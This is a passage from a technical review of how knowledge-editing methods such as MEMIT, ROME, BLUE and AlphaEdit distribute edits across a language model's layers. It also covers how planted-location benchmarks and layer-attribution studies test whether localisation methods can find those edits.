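A bigger problem is how the bound defines error. It compares each layer's weight change with the exact change, which would make the whole edit at that layer alone, but in MEMIT each layer makes only part of the edit. Suppose the same vector works at every layer, nothing is lost on the way, and each of six layers correctly writes one sixth of it. The complete edit would be perfect, but layer 3's change would still count as wrong by five sixths.

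Li and colleagues acknowledge that the error need not rise when its upper bound does. They could not obtain a useful lower bound because the smallest singular value of $Q$ can be close to zero. They still conclude that errors grow with the number of successive edits, because the keys of earlier edits add a growing term $K_pK_p^T$ to the matrix in $Q$. But that matrix is inverted, so a larger term can make $Q$ smaller. In one dimension, $Q$ becomes $k/(c_0+k^2+k_p^2)$, which shrinks as $k_p$ grows.

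Their experiments support the conclusion better than the bound does. The advantage of separately computed vectors generally grew with longer sequences and larger batches, although it measures weight error only indirectly.

### Editing only the first and last layers

Li and colleagues found that two layers were nearly always enough for an edit. They ran a separate search at each layer, starting with the lowest, and stopped once the loss on the new answer fell below 0.05. In GPT-J, the search took an average of 10.5 steps at layer 3, 1.7 at layer 4, 0.1 at layer 5 and none at the remaining layers. In Llama-3-8B, the averages for layers 4 to 8 were 25.0, 11.1, 0.6, 0 and 0.

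This led to BLUE (Boundary Layer UpdatE), which edits only the first and last layers of the usual range and computes a separate vector for each. In Llama-3-8B, BLUE edits layers 4 and 8 but not 5 to 7. In an ablation with 3,000 edits, this pair worked better than the alternatives.

Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 35.59% from adding BLUE to four editing methods in three models. The twelve relative gains behind this average range from 0.03% to 144.52%, with a median of about 13%. Two of them, for MEMIT and a related method called PRUNE in Llama-3-8B, make up almost two thirds of the total. Both methods had largely broken down in that model after 2,000 edits in 20 batches, so even a return to normal performance counts as a very large relative gain.

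When all the facts are inserted in one batch, as in MEMIT's original test, the benefit is smaller and has a drawback. The table shows success rates on CounterFact in percent.

| Model and edits | Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 20 batches of 100 | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6 | 94.1 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, one batch of 10,000 | MEMIT | 93.5 | 74.1 | 84.2 |
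| | MEMIT with BLUE | 99.3 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-J, 20 batches of 100 | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| | MEMIT with BLUE | 99.7 | 96.9 | 74.6 |
| GPT-J, one batch of 10,000 | MEMIT | 98.7 | 87.1 | 74.1 |
| | MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6 | 97.4 | 64.9 |

BLUE's success shows that the first edited layer can do much more than its MEMIT share suggests. A test that finds little of a fact in layer 4 may therefore be correct for a MEMIT edit but wrong for a BLUE edit of the same fact. BLUE's success does not show which fault of MEMIT it corrects, because BLUE changes the number of layers and the direction and size of the vectors at the same time.

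### Early shares in a complete edit

A layer's share that has almost no effect alone can still matter to the finished edit. When Liu and colleagues edited all five target layers of Llama-3-8B instead of layer 8 alone, the success rate on paraphrases rose from 48.3% to 78.7%.

Layer 8 closes only about half of the gap it receives. It reduced the gap from 1.00 to 0.55 on its own, and from 0.69 to 0.36 after edits to the four lower layers. The lower layers therefore brought the final state only 0.19 closer to its target, but this raised the success rate on the edited prompts by 21 percentage points. Chen and colleagues (*DOW-KE*) likewise found with AlphaEdit that the remaining gap shrank as they edited more layers, but never reached zero.

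*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tests this directly by saving MEMIT's weight changes to five layers and applying different subsets of them to the original model. It measures a side effect of editing with a dispersion ratio, where 1 means no change. The ratio was 0.62 after the full edit. Applying any single layer's change had almost no effect, with ratios between 0.97 and 1.03. Leaving out any single layer's change gave 0.79 to 0.85, which undid about half of the effect.

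The five layers' separate effects add up to about 0.03, compared with 0.38 for the full edit. The five losses from removing one layer's share of the edit add up to two to three times the full effect. Neither test divides the effect among the layers or shows a steep gradient across them. However, this experiment measured a side effect on the model's general behaviour, not edit success, and the two may depend on the layers differently.

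### Incomplete edits and repeated passes

If MEMIT's shares do not add up to the target change, running the method again should add some of the missing change. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) tested this with batches of 1,000 facts in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*. They call a failed edit an UnderEdit and an unwanted change to a neighbouring fact an OverEdit.

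In each pass they computed new targets from the current model and spread the changes over the layers again. They stopped when the new answer's perplexity (here, the inverse of its probability, averaged over facts) came within 1 of the value the target states would give. In GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, this gap fell from 11,360 after one pass to 0.47 after four. The new answer was the model's top prediction for 79.0% of facts after the first pass and 99.7% after the fourth. On paraphrases this share rose from 22.0% to 35.7%, but accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell from 75.0% to 68.7%.

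Most of the improvement came from spreading the changes again, since the target states gave much the same perplexity in every round. So in many failed edits, the search had found a state that would give the new answer, but the edited weights did not produce that state. GPT-J needed only two passes and had little room to improve, with 99.0% already correct after the first.

Repeating the pass does not necessarily make the shares more equal. If every pass in Llama-3-8B closed the same fractions of the gap as the first, layer 8 would still account for about half of the total. In practice the fractions would probably change, because each pass alters the keys that later layers receive. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes a related problem in Qwen3-8B. When edits arrive one after another, the statistics saved for every layer above the first become outdated as the layers below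 change.

A second pass can also ruin the model. In Llama 2 7B, it reduced the share of correct edited answers from 91.7% to 14.3% and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 42 to about 9,400. Baghel and colleagues suspect that some feature of this model's training makes it unstable, and that MEMIT's imprecise updates add to the problem. With PMET, a similar editor, a second pass slightly improved results in the same model.

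Making all the shares larger is not a good alternative. When Chen and colleagues multiplied AlphaEdit's weight changes by different factors, larger factors made more edits succeed but damaged more neighbouring facts. The best overall score came at a factor of 0.9, slightly below the original size.

### One direction for every layer

MEMIT searches for a target only at the last edited layer and uses the result to set the direction of change in all the other edited layers. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, describe the change as having a single direction for each fact and language, with only its length varying between layers. Like Li and colleagues, they leave the repeated measurement out of their formula. In MEMIT itself, the direction can change slightly between layers, because the edits to later layers are also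 meant to correct any drift away from that direction caused by earlier edits.

Their experiments examine what happens when a prompt needs a different direction. They edited facts in English in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 4B, then asked about them in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Let $r_1$ be the change that the English edit writes and $r_2$ the change that an edit in the other language would need. A prompt in that language triggers only a fraction $\alpha$ of $r_1$, which for ROME is the overlap coefficient between the two keys. Splitting $r_2$ into $\gamma r_1$ and a perpendicular part $r_2^\perp$ gives the relative error

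$$\frac{\|r_2-\alpha r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

For German, $\alpha$ reached about 0.4 near layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and was lower elsewhere. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. Since this fraction varies by layer, the layers' shares of the same edit may differ between German and English prompts. A layer's share therefore depends on both the fact and the prompt, even though the weight changes are fixed.

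For ROME edits at layer 20, the perpendicular part accounted for more than 90% of the squared error in German, where the averages were $\gamma = 0.47$, $\alpha = 0.21$ and a perpendicular length of 0.91. Verma and colleagues then trained the model to give the same fact similar internal states in different languages. This raised $\alpha$ to 0.86 but lowered the perpendicular length only to 0.86. The success rate in German fell from 72.6% to 61.2%, perhaps because German prompts now triggered more of the English change than was needed.

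These figures come from ROME. MEMIT worked poorly in this study even in English, with a success rate of 5.2% on CounterFact. The comparison is between languages at the same layer, so it also does not measure how well a direction found at layer 8 works at layer 4.

Verma and colleagues also tested whether choosing a better layer would solve the problem. For each of 82 facts, they chose whichever of seven layers had the smallest perpendicular part, using information about the other language that an editor would not normally have. The best layer varied widely between facts, but the average perpendicular length fell only to between 0.77 and 0.80.

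## Tests in which the storage location is known in advance

Researchers usually check a localisation method by editing the place it identifies or by comparing it with another method. But edits can succeed in layers that had no part in recalling the original fact, and two methods can agree because they share a bias. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, for example, supplements causal tracing in LLaDA-8B and Dream-v0-7B with gradient attribution and tests that switch off MLP layers. When such methods agree, the result is less likely to be an error specific to one of them, but they could all still have identified the wrong weights.

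A more direct check is to plant the information. The experimenter chooses some weights, trains only those on something new, then tests whether a method finds them. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, point out that using one attribution method's results as the ground truth for another would be circular. Planting avoids this because the experimenter fixes the location before training on the new data.

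A model may store planted information differently from facts it learned in pretraining, so a method that scores well on planted information may not work on facts from pretraining. This matters less here because MEMIT's facts are also planted.

### Sentences in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, introduced a planted test, the INJ benchmark. They used models trained on text from before 2021 and 156 sentences defining things that became well known that year, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons at random across all layers. A neuron here is one entry of the key, and its weights are the matching column of $W_{out}$. They trained only those columns until the model had memorised the sentence, then went back to the original model for the next sentence.

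The study compared five ways of finding the neurons. Activations scores each neuron by its activity in a single run, and Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time. Integrated gradients raises a layer's activity gradually from zero to its real level and adds up the gradients along the way. Slimming and Hard Concrete, both adapted from network pruning, learn a mask over all the neurons at once. The mask switches off as many neurons as possible while still letting the model reproduce the sentence.

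All five methods did far better than chance. With 0.1% of neurons planted and 0.5% selected, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of four models. Recall was higher with 0.1% planted than with 1%, possibly because the information was more concentrated. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the neurons they trained may contribute nothing to the memory, in which case correctly ignoring them would lower a method's score.

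These scores provide little evidence about layers, however, because every method selected the same percentage of neurons in each layer. In another test, Chang and colleagues ranked all the model's neurons together. The table shows the percentage of planted neurons found when 0.1% of neurons were planted and 0.1% were selected.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
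| Hard Concrete | 51.2 | 49.8 | 45.6 | 28.7 |
| Slimming | 62.7 | 18.1 | 45.0 | 39.1 |
| Zero-Out | 57.4 | 14.7 | 16.4 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 36.0 | 2.5 | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| Activations | 9.0 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Recall was generally lower when the methods didn't have to select a fixed percentage of neurons from each layer. For integrated gradients in GPT-2 small, it fell from about 54% to 36%. All the methods gave higher scores to neurons in the bottom layers and hardly ever selected any from the upper ones. With a MEMIT edit, the same bias would favour low layers wherever the edit was. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which reuses the code for Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, also ranks neurons within each layer and switches off the same proportion in each, so it doesn't test the choice of layer either.

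### Deleting what a model has memorised

In Chang and colleagues' second benchmark, DEL, the storage location is not known in advance. They collected sequences that three models had memorised in pretraining, switched off the neurons that each method selected and measured how much of each sequence the model forgot. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target sequence, but also by 14.7 points on other memorised sequences. With integrated gradients, the drops were 32.3 and 4.9 points.

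The methods ranked in the same overall order as on INJ when judged by how much of the target they erased. Hard Concrete was slightly ahead of Slimming, followed by Zero-Out and integrated gradients, with Activations last. This agreement gives some support to using deletion tests when the true location is unknown. But the order depends on the goal, since integrated gradients did the least damage to other sequences. The agreement also doesn't show that the methods deleted the right neurons for a particular sequence.

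Chang and colleagues think the pruning methods did best because they evaluate many neurons together. Zero-Out measures each neuron's effect separately, and the neurons it selected were not the most damaging to remove as a group. A test that removes MEMIT's weight changes from one layer at a time has the same weakness.

### Wrong labels in two chosen layers

The closest precedent for finding MEMIT's layers is a control experiment by Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*. They used four 12-layer models (BERT, OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) and text classification tasks, such as recognising the emotion in a tweet. They gave 15% of the training examples a wrong label, which the model had to memorise. Training on the task with the wrong labels could change only one pair of layers (1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12). A second task changed all the layers at the same time,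 so the layers trained on the wrong labels were not the only ones with new weights.

Dankers and Titov tested four techniques:

- Layer swapping replaces layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels.
- Layer retraining resets layers to their pretrained weights and trains them again on correctly labelled examples.
- Forgetting gradients measure how strongly each layer would need to change for the model to forget the wrong labels.
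- Probing trains a classifier on each layer's states to recognise the mislabelled examples, and credits the layers where its performance improves.

Accuracy at one is the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked layer was one of the two planted ones. Accuracy at two is the percentage of the top two layers that were correct. Random guessing would give 17% on either measure. Over nine tasks, swapping and retraining were nearly perfect, while gradients and probing scored just over 60% on accuracy at one. For Pythia, gradients were barely better than random guessing.

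The gradients also needed correcting because they pointed to BERT's final layers even when those layers were frozen during training. Dankers and Titov subtracted the gradients of correctly labelled examples and divided the result by a frozen model's gradients. On the two tasks they used to develop this correction, accuracy rose from 58% to 75% for BERT and GPT-Neo, but stayed at 58% for OPT and 8% for Pythia.

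Dankers and Titov warn that swapping and retraining succeed partly because of the experiment's design. They confined the memory to whole layers, which are also what these techniques replace. When they let every layer learn the wrong labels, changing any single layer usually removed less than 15% of the memorised labels. In two tasks they examined more closely, removing all of them required changing 7 to 10 layers.

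The control experiment also doesn't test how the memory was divided between the two layers. If layer 6 stored nearly all of it and layer 7 almost none, a method that ranked layer 7 first would still get a perfect score.

### Personal data in scattered weights

LACUNA extends planted tests to larger models and many items. Boglioni and colleagues planted the details of 1,200 invented people in OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Alongside this data, they trained the models on ordinary text, which could change all the weights. They criticise INJ for training its models only on the planted sentence.

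The benchmark scores unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget particular data, by whether their changes fall on the planted weights. The score is the probability that a random planted weight ranks above a random other weight, so guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a method that trains the model against the unwanted answers, scored 0.515, slightly more than AlphaEdit and MemFlex. A method given the planted locations scored 0.915.

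AlphaEdit's low score does not test causal tracing, because Boglioni and colleagues took the early and middle layers it edits from earlier work and did not run a trace. AlphaEdit also changes only certain MLP matrices, so it cannot change most of the planted weights, but its score did not improve when limited to those matrices. The planted weights in LACUNA are spread at random over nearly all the layers, so there is no particular layer to find.

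*MIB* (2025) also uses models with known answers to score localisation methods, but the answers are circuits, not stored facts.

### How a MEMIT edit differs

| | INJ | Wrong labels | LACUNA | MEMIT in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted item | Sentence | Class label | Personal details | Fact triple |
| How it is written | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Further pretraining | Least-squares formula |
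| Weights available | 0.1% or 1% of MLP neurons | Two layers | 5% of eligible weights per group | Six output matrices |
| Items per model | 1 | 15% of a training set | 1,200 people | Up to 10,000 facts |
| Known location | Neurons | Layers | Individual weights | Each layer's share of each fact |

The recall figures from INJ don't carry over to MEMIT. A fact's term $r_ib_i^T$ changes every column of the output matrix for which $b_i$ has a nonzero entry, normally all of them, so there is no small set of neurons to find. Because INJ puts only one sentence in each model, it also can't measure interference between thousands of facts in the same matrices.

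The planted items also differ from MEMIT edits. Chang and colleagues distinguish memorising a sequence, which means reproducing it almost word for word, from knowing a fact, which has to survive paraphrasing. MEMIT writes its change at the last subject token, whereas a memorised sentence can depend on the neurons' activity at every token. None of the three experiments scored causal tracing or splitting an answer's logit by layer, so we can't use their accuracy figures to predict how well these methods would find a MEMIT edit.

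The methods' biases are more likely to carry over to MEMIT. Several methods favoured the bottom or final layers for reasons unrelated to the planted information, so a test for MEMIT needs a comparison with the unedited model. The success of layer swapping also suggests that switching weight changes on and off can identify the edited layers, but it doesn't show that this can measure how much each layer contributes.

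MEMIT has a clear advantage over fine-tuning as a planted test because each layer's share of the edit is known exactly, while fine-tuning does not show how much each trainable weight contributes.

### A scored test for MEMIT

A test that always used the standard layers, such as layers 4 to 8, which Cao and colleagues edited in Llama 2 7B, would be too easy because a method could always name those layers and be right. The order of the layers' shares is also predictable. In Llama-3-8B, each edited layer contributes more on average than the one before, so assuming that higher layers have larger shares would give a perfect ranking without any measurement. The experimenter therefore has to vary both the range of edited layers and their shares.

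In GPT-J, the experimenter could edit six consecutive layers, drawing the first at random from layers 0 to 14 and computing the target change at the last layer of each range. A pilot run should check that edits succeed about equally often in every range, since MEMIT works poorly in late layers. Picking six of the 28 layers at random would find 21% of the edited ones on average. Always naming layers 7 to 12 would find 40%, because middle layers belong to more of the possible ranges, so 40% is the baseline a method should beat.

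**Varying the shares.** Each fact $i$ gets random positive weights $w_i^l$ that add up to 1 over the edited layers. They replace MEMIT's usual divisor:

$$r_i^l = \frac{w_i^l}{\sum_{j=l}^{L}w_i^j}\,(z_i-h_i^L)$$

Equal weights give the ordinary MEMIT rule. If the fit is perfect and nothing is lost on the way, layer $l$ writes $w_i^l\delta_i$. The weights can differ between facts in the same batch, so knowing which matrices changed is not enough to rank the layers for a particular fact. Every fact should have a different subject so that no two share a key.

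**Keeping the record.** The ground truth is the share that each layer of the finished model writes, not the random weight. As a fraction of the target change, it is

$$s_i^l = \frac{\delta_i\cdot\Delta^l k_i^l}{\delta_i\cdot\delta_i}$$

The record should also include the fact's own term and the change at layer $L$ after each step. That change is the ground truth for methods that measure what a layer contributes at layer $L$.

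To keep the test blind, a second researcher receives the prompts and the old and new answers, but not the edited range or the shares. They write code that scores every layer for every fact, and finalize it before seeing any results. The first researcher then runs the code on both the edited and the original model to correct for layers that score highly without an edit. Methods that compare the two models' weights need a separate ranking, because subtracting one set of weights from the other immediately reveals the edited layers.

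The weights could reveal the storage location. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the planted weights in LACUNA, and it did little better than guessing (F1 of 0.485 against 0.438). MEMIT's matrices may be easier to recognise, so code for tracing or attribution should use only the model's activity.

The tests should also phrase each fact in several ways. *KnowledgeDebugger* found that causal traces of other facts changed with the wording, much as those for the Eiffel Tower did, although the peaks tended to fall in a similar region. If the phrasings differ only in the text after the subject, any change in the ranking is an error of the method.

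One score for a method's ranking of the layers is the percentage of the six top-ranked layers that are in the edited range. Another is the percentage of pairs of edited layers that the method puts in the right order. Six layers form 15 pairs, and a random ranking gets half of them right on average.

How a measurement is converted into layer scores can determine whether the layers are ranked correctly. Suppose layers 10 to 15 contribute shares of 0.30, 0.08, 0.24, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.13 to the change. Copying the edited model's state into the original model after each layer would ideally recover 0.30, 0.38, 0.62, 0.67, 0.87 and 1.00 of the change. Ranking the layers by these totals puts only 5 of the 15 pairs in the right order, which is worse than guessing. Ranking them by the increase at each layer gets all 15 right.

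All the facts in a batch share the same range of edited layers, so 10,000 facts in one model provide only one trial of whether a method can find that range. A hundred models with 100 facts each would give 100 trials and still provide 10,000 facts to rank. Repeating the test with one fact per model and then with 10,000 per model would show how much interference lowers the scores. Failed edits need separate scores because a layer can write a large share even if the new answer never appears. For their attribution study, Cao and colleagues kept about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method and used only facts that the original model had answered correctly.

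## Layer attribution on models after editing

None of the planted tests scored layer attribution, but two studies have applied it to models edited with MEMIT. Both attribute most of the new object's score to attention layers well above the edited range and very little to the edited MLP layers. This is expected if the edit works as intended, so a low attribution score does not mean that an edited layer wrote little.

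### Four ways of editing

Cao and colleagues measured the contribution of each attention and MLP layer at the final token, for the new and old objects, before and after an edit. They compared MEMIT with ROME, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt with 16 worked examples. The table shows which MLP layers each method changed and how often it succeeded on 120 CounterFact edits.

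| Method | Layers changed in GPT-2 XL | Success rate | Layers changed in Llama 2 7B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 97% | 21 | 45% |
| ROME | 17 | 100% | 5 | 100% |
| MEMIT | 13–17 | 81% | 4–8 | 100% |
| In-context editing | None | 99% | None | 100% |

For successful edits, all four methods gave similar attribution profiles. Attention in the middle and late layers contributed most of the increase in the new object's score. Attention and MLPs in the middle layers together lowered the old object's score. MLP layers added almost nothing to the new object's score in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in Llama 2.

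Attribution therefore gave similar overall profiles whether the weights had changed at layer 0, at layer 17, across layers 13 to 17, or not at all. The overall profile alone would not show whether or where the weights had changed. These profiles are averages over about 50 edits per method, and finer differences between the methods may exist.

Cao and colleagues also used the profile to choose where to intervene. Their method, MEGA, shifts the outputs of chosen components while the model runs, without changing any weights. It moves them towards outputs that go with the new answer, which it learns from states at the final token. In GPT-2 XL, shifting attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 succeeded in 98% of cases, compared with 18% for layers 0 to 25. Shifting MLP outputs succeeded in at most about 4% of cases, and in less than 1% for layers 0 to 25, which include all the layers MEMIT edits.

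MEMIT reached 81% by changing MLP layers 13 to 17. The results probably differ because MEMIT acts at the subject, while MEGA learns from the final token. The failure of MLP steering is therefore not evidence that MLP layers cannot hold an inserted fact.

Cao and colleagues reset the weights after each edit, so all of these were single edits. Facts inserted in a MEMIT batch interfere with each other, so we cannot tell from these results how much of an attention layer's score would come from the Jordan edit if it were part of a batch.

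### A batch of 1,000 facts

Layer attribution also traces most of the effect of a mass edit to attention. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, used MEMIT to insert 1,000 CounterFact facts at once and projected each layer's attention and MLP output onto the vocabulary. In GPT-2 XL, where they edited layers 13 to 17, MLP contributions rose modestly in those layers, and attention contributions rose much more at about layers 25 to 35. In Llama 3.2 3B, where they edited layers 4 to 8, MLP contributions hardly changed in those layers, but attention contributions rose sharply at layers 17 to 22.

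After editing, GPT-2 XL's edited layers contributed modestly more to the new objects, but they also contributed more to the old ones. The old and new objects usually belong to the same category, so a vector that favours chemical elements in general would raise the logits of both "radium" and "krypton". Taking the difference between the two logits would remove this shared increase.

The flat result in Llama 3.2 may partly reflect the method, because projecting onto the vocabulary works badly for low layers. Liu and colleagues found that in the larger Llama-3-8B, where MEMIT edits the same five layers, those layers close 64% of the distance to the target state. Evidently, layers can move the state at the subject most of the way to its target before their outputs look like the new answer.

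ROME edits a single layer, so its effect is easier to detect in that layer than MEMIT's, which is divided among several. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution was 4.55, compared with 0.13 in the original model. A spike like this is expected at the subject, where the edited layer writes its change. At the final token, it would mean that the edited matrix also responded to the end of the prompt.

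Holmov and colleagues averaged their curves over 1,000 facts. Their results extend the single-edit pattern to a real batch but do not show whether attribution could rank the edited layers for a single fact.

### Why the edited layers get little credit

MEMIT changes only MLP layers, but layer attribution attributes the edited answer to attention because it decomposes the residual stream only at the final token. The edited layers write at the "Jordan" token, and later attention layers carry the signal from there to the final token.

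The edited matrices also process the final token, but they would add much of the inserted change there only if that token's key triggered the edit, which MEMIT's least-squares problem discourages.

The edited layers therefore have a large indirect effect on the answer but almost no direct one. Suppose the inserted signal adds 3 logits to the answer and reaches the final token only through attention at layer 20. Attribution then assigns all 3 logits to layer 20 and none to the edited layers. Restoring the original matrices in layers 3 to 8 removes 3 logits, and so does stopping layer 20 from reading the change at "Jordan". The two losses add up to 6 because the same signal passes through both places in sequence.

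Real measurements show a similar overlap. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), Wang, Tang and colleagues edited layer 5 of GPT-J with ROME. They tested it on prompts such as "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in", which state the edited fact and then ask about a neighbouring subject. The full edit lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 5.26 percentage points. They then copied outputs from the edited model into the original one, six layers at a time. Copying MLP outputs near the edited layer lowered the probability by up to 4.59 points, and copying attention outputs in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74.

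The two effects add up to 8.33 points, well above the total, so they are not separate portions of the damage. A natural reading is that the MLP outputs introduce the signal and the attention outputs contain it after it has moved to the final token, so copying either one produces most of the effect.

Attribution can follow the signal one step further back. At an attention head that reads "Jordan" with weight $\alpha$, let $V$ be the matrix that turns the state there into the head's output. If $w_{new}$ is the unembedding vector for "baseball", and $\rho$ and $\rho_J$ are the normalisation factors at the final token and at "Jordan", then the part of the head's contribution that comes directly from the edit at layer $l$ is

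$$C^l = \frac{\alpha}{\rho\,\rho_J}\; w_{new}\cdot V\,\Delta^l k^l$$

This calculation keeps the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values from the actual run. Summing the result over all later heads gives each edited layer its own score.

The score still misses any effect that a layer's share has on the head through other layers. If layer 6 responds to layer 4's share by adding a useful vector, the score attributes that vector's effect to layer 6. Such responses are probably common for early shares, since later layers change the direction of those shares so much. The formula also requires the saved weight changes, and anyone who has those can measure the shares directly.

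### Changes in the residual stream

Comparing the residual streams of the edited and original models requires no projection onto the vocabulary. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. It measured the length of the difference between the two models' states at each layer, averaged over 40 prompts about edited facts and 40 from other tasks. The difference became substantial from the edited layers onwards.

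On the same prompt, the original and edited models have identical hidden states until the first edited layer. The first layer where the states differ is therefore exactly the lower end of the edited range. The upper end is harder to find, because the difference continues through later layers and can grow even where the weights are unchanged. MEMIT edits layers 3 through 8 in GPT-J, so this test would identify layer 3 but not layer 8.

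Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated tasks. Fine-tuning changed the states much more than editing did, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. Edits that survived had produced larger changes in the residual stream than edits that fine-tuning erased.

The unedited layers affected whether an edit survived almost as much as the edited ones did. The table shows results for 1,000 CounterFact facts that Cheng and colleagues inserted into Llama 2 7B with AlphaEdit. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one.

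| Layers fine-tuned after editing | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| All | 90.6% |
| Only the edited layers | 57.8% |
| Only the unedited layers | 60.3% |

Fine-tuning every layer did the least damage, perhaps because each layer then had to change less. The result for the unedited layers fits the idea that an edit depends on the rest of the signal's path through the model. But those layers lie on both sides of the edited range, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Changes below the range alter the keys that trigger the edit, while changes above it alter what the model does with the signal.

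### Do edits work by "overattention"?

Holmov and colleagues go further, arguing from the rise in attention contributions that edited layers write an unusually strong signal. In their account, later attention concentrates too heavily on this signal, and this "overattention" makes edits succeed.

A larger attention contribution does not by itself mean more attention. Suppose a head gives "Jordan" weight $\alpha$ before the edit and $\alpha'$ after it, while the state there changes from $h$ to $h'$. Leaving out normalisation, what the head takes from "Jordan" changes by

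$$\alpha' V h' - \alpha V h = \alpha V(h'-h) + (\alpha'-\alpha)V h'$$

Layer attribution measures the sum of the two terms. The first is new content that arrives through unchanged attention, and only the second involves a change in where the head attends. If the weight stays at 0.3 and the content's score for "baseball" rises from 0 to 10, the head's contribution rises by 3 without any overattention. If the weight also rises to 0.4, the contribution rises by 4, and only 1 of that comes from extra attention.

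Holmov and colleagues' comparison also exaggerates how unusual the edited signal is. In GPT-2 XL, the edited objects had an average probability of 61.4% after MEMIT, while the original objects averaged only 4.6% in the unedited model. MEMIT searches for a target that makes the new object very likely, so the attention contributions for that object should be larger than those for facts the model barely produces. Ordinary facts with a probability of about 60% would be a fairer comparison. In Llama 3.2, the edited objects averaged only about 0.01%, which is too low to call them "dominant".

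Holmov and colleagues also trained a mask that switches off part of an edited MLP matrix, which reverses most edits and removes the rise in attention contributions. This result does not distinguish between the two explanations either, because stopping the signal at its source would lower the attention contribution whether or not the attention weights had changed.

Wang and colleagues found that editing does change the attention weights themselves, which they call attention drift. On prompts where the edited subject appeared but the new object was the wrong answer, drift correlated with the probability of the new object. The correlation was 0.49 when the question concerned a neighbouring subject and 0.62 when it concerned another relation of the edited subject. The largest change in any one head's attention to the subject predicted the error better than the total change over all heads.

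They also tested the effect causally by running the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. This reduced the wrong answer's probability by 54.0% on one type of prompt and 89.6% on the other. Attention drift is therefore a major cause of the edit's side effects.

The edit itself seems to depend on attention drift much less than its side effects do. Wang and colleagues' method, SADR, finds the heads whose attention drifts most and penalises that drift while the editor searches for its target. If edits required strong drift in these heads, the penalty should make them fail. Across the models and editing methods tested, edit success fell by only 0.19%, while performance on the two types of side-effect prompt improved by up to 130.9% and 295.8%.

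SADR restricts only some heads, so moderate attention drift in the other heads may still help edits succeed. Running the edited prompt with all attention weights fixed at their original values would test this more directly. The evidence so far supports the claim that edits act through attention, but not the claim that excessive attention makes them succeed.

### Other relations of the same subject

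An edit to one relation often affects others. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang et al., 2026) measures how often a single MEMIT edit makes the new object more likely than the correct answer to a different question. The figures in brackets are for the unedited models.

| Model | Same subject, other relation | Other subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|
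| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% (2.2%) | 18.3% (10.4%) |
| Mistral-7B | 70.3% (2.4%) | 21.2% (16.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.3% (6.3%) | 18.6% (13.8%) |

Wang and colleagues found that after MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the correct answer to a question about another relation of the same subject was more likely than the new object in 17.4% of cases, down from 79.7% before editing. For example, after an edit that changed Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, "baseball" would often be more likely than the correct answer to a question about his birthplace.

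The edited layers cannot limit the edit to one relation on their own, because they act at "Jordan", before the model has read the relation. Each layer writes exactly the same share of the edit for "Michael Jordan was born in" as for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The weights therefore store something closer to "Michael Jordan goes with baseball" than to a complete fact triple, and later attention has to filter out the inserted signal when it is not relevant.

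Both prompts would then give the same location at "Jordan", but attribution at the final token could differ between them. A high score for an attention layer on the sports prompt reflects how the model answers that question, not a fixed property of the inserted fact.

The settings of an edit also affect how far its effects spread. MEMIT normally uses a high learning rate to find its target state, and Ye and colleagues found that this produces states with far larger norms than ordinary ones. Lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.01 brought the norms back to the usual range and reduced overfitting more effectively than MEMIT-LTI, a variant designed for that purpose.

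### Does the old fact survive?

Holmov and colleagues also argue that MEMIT suppresses the old fact without erasing it. MEMIT leaves all attention weights, and all MLP layers outside its range, unchanged. Any information about the old fact in those weights therefore remains, though this does not show that the model can still use it.

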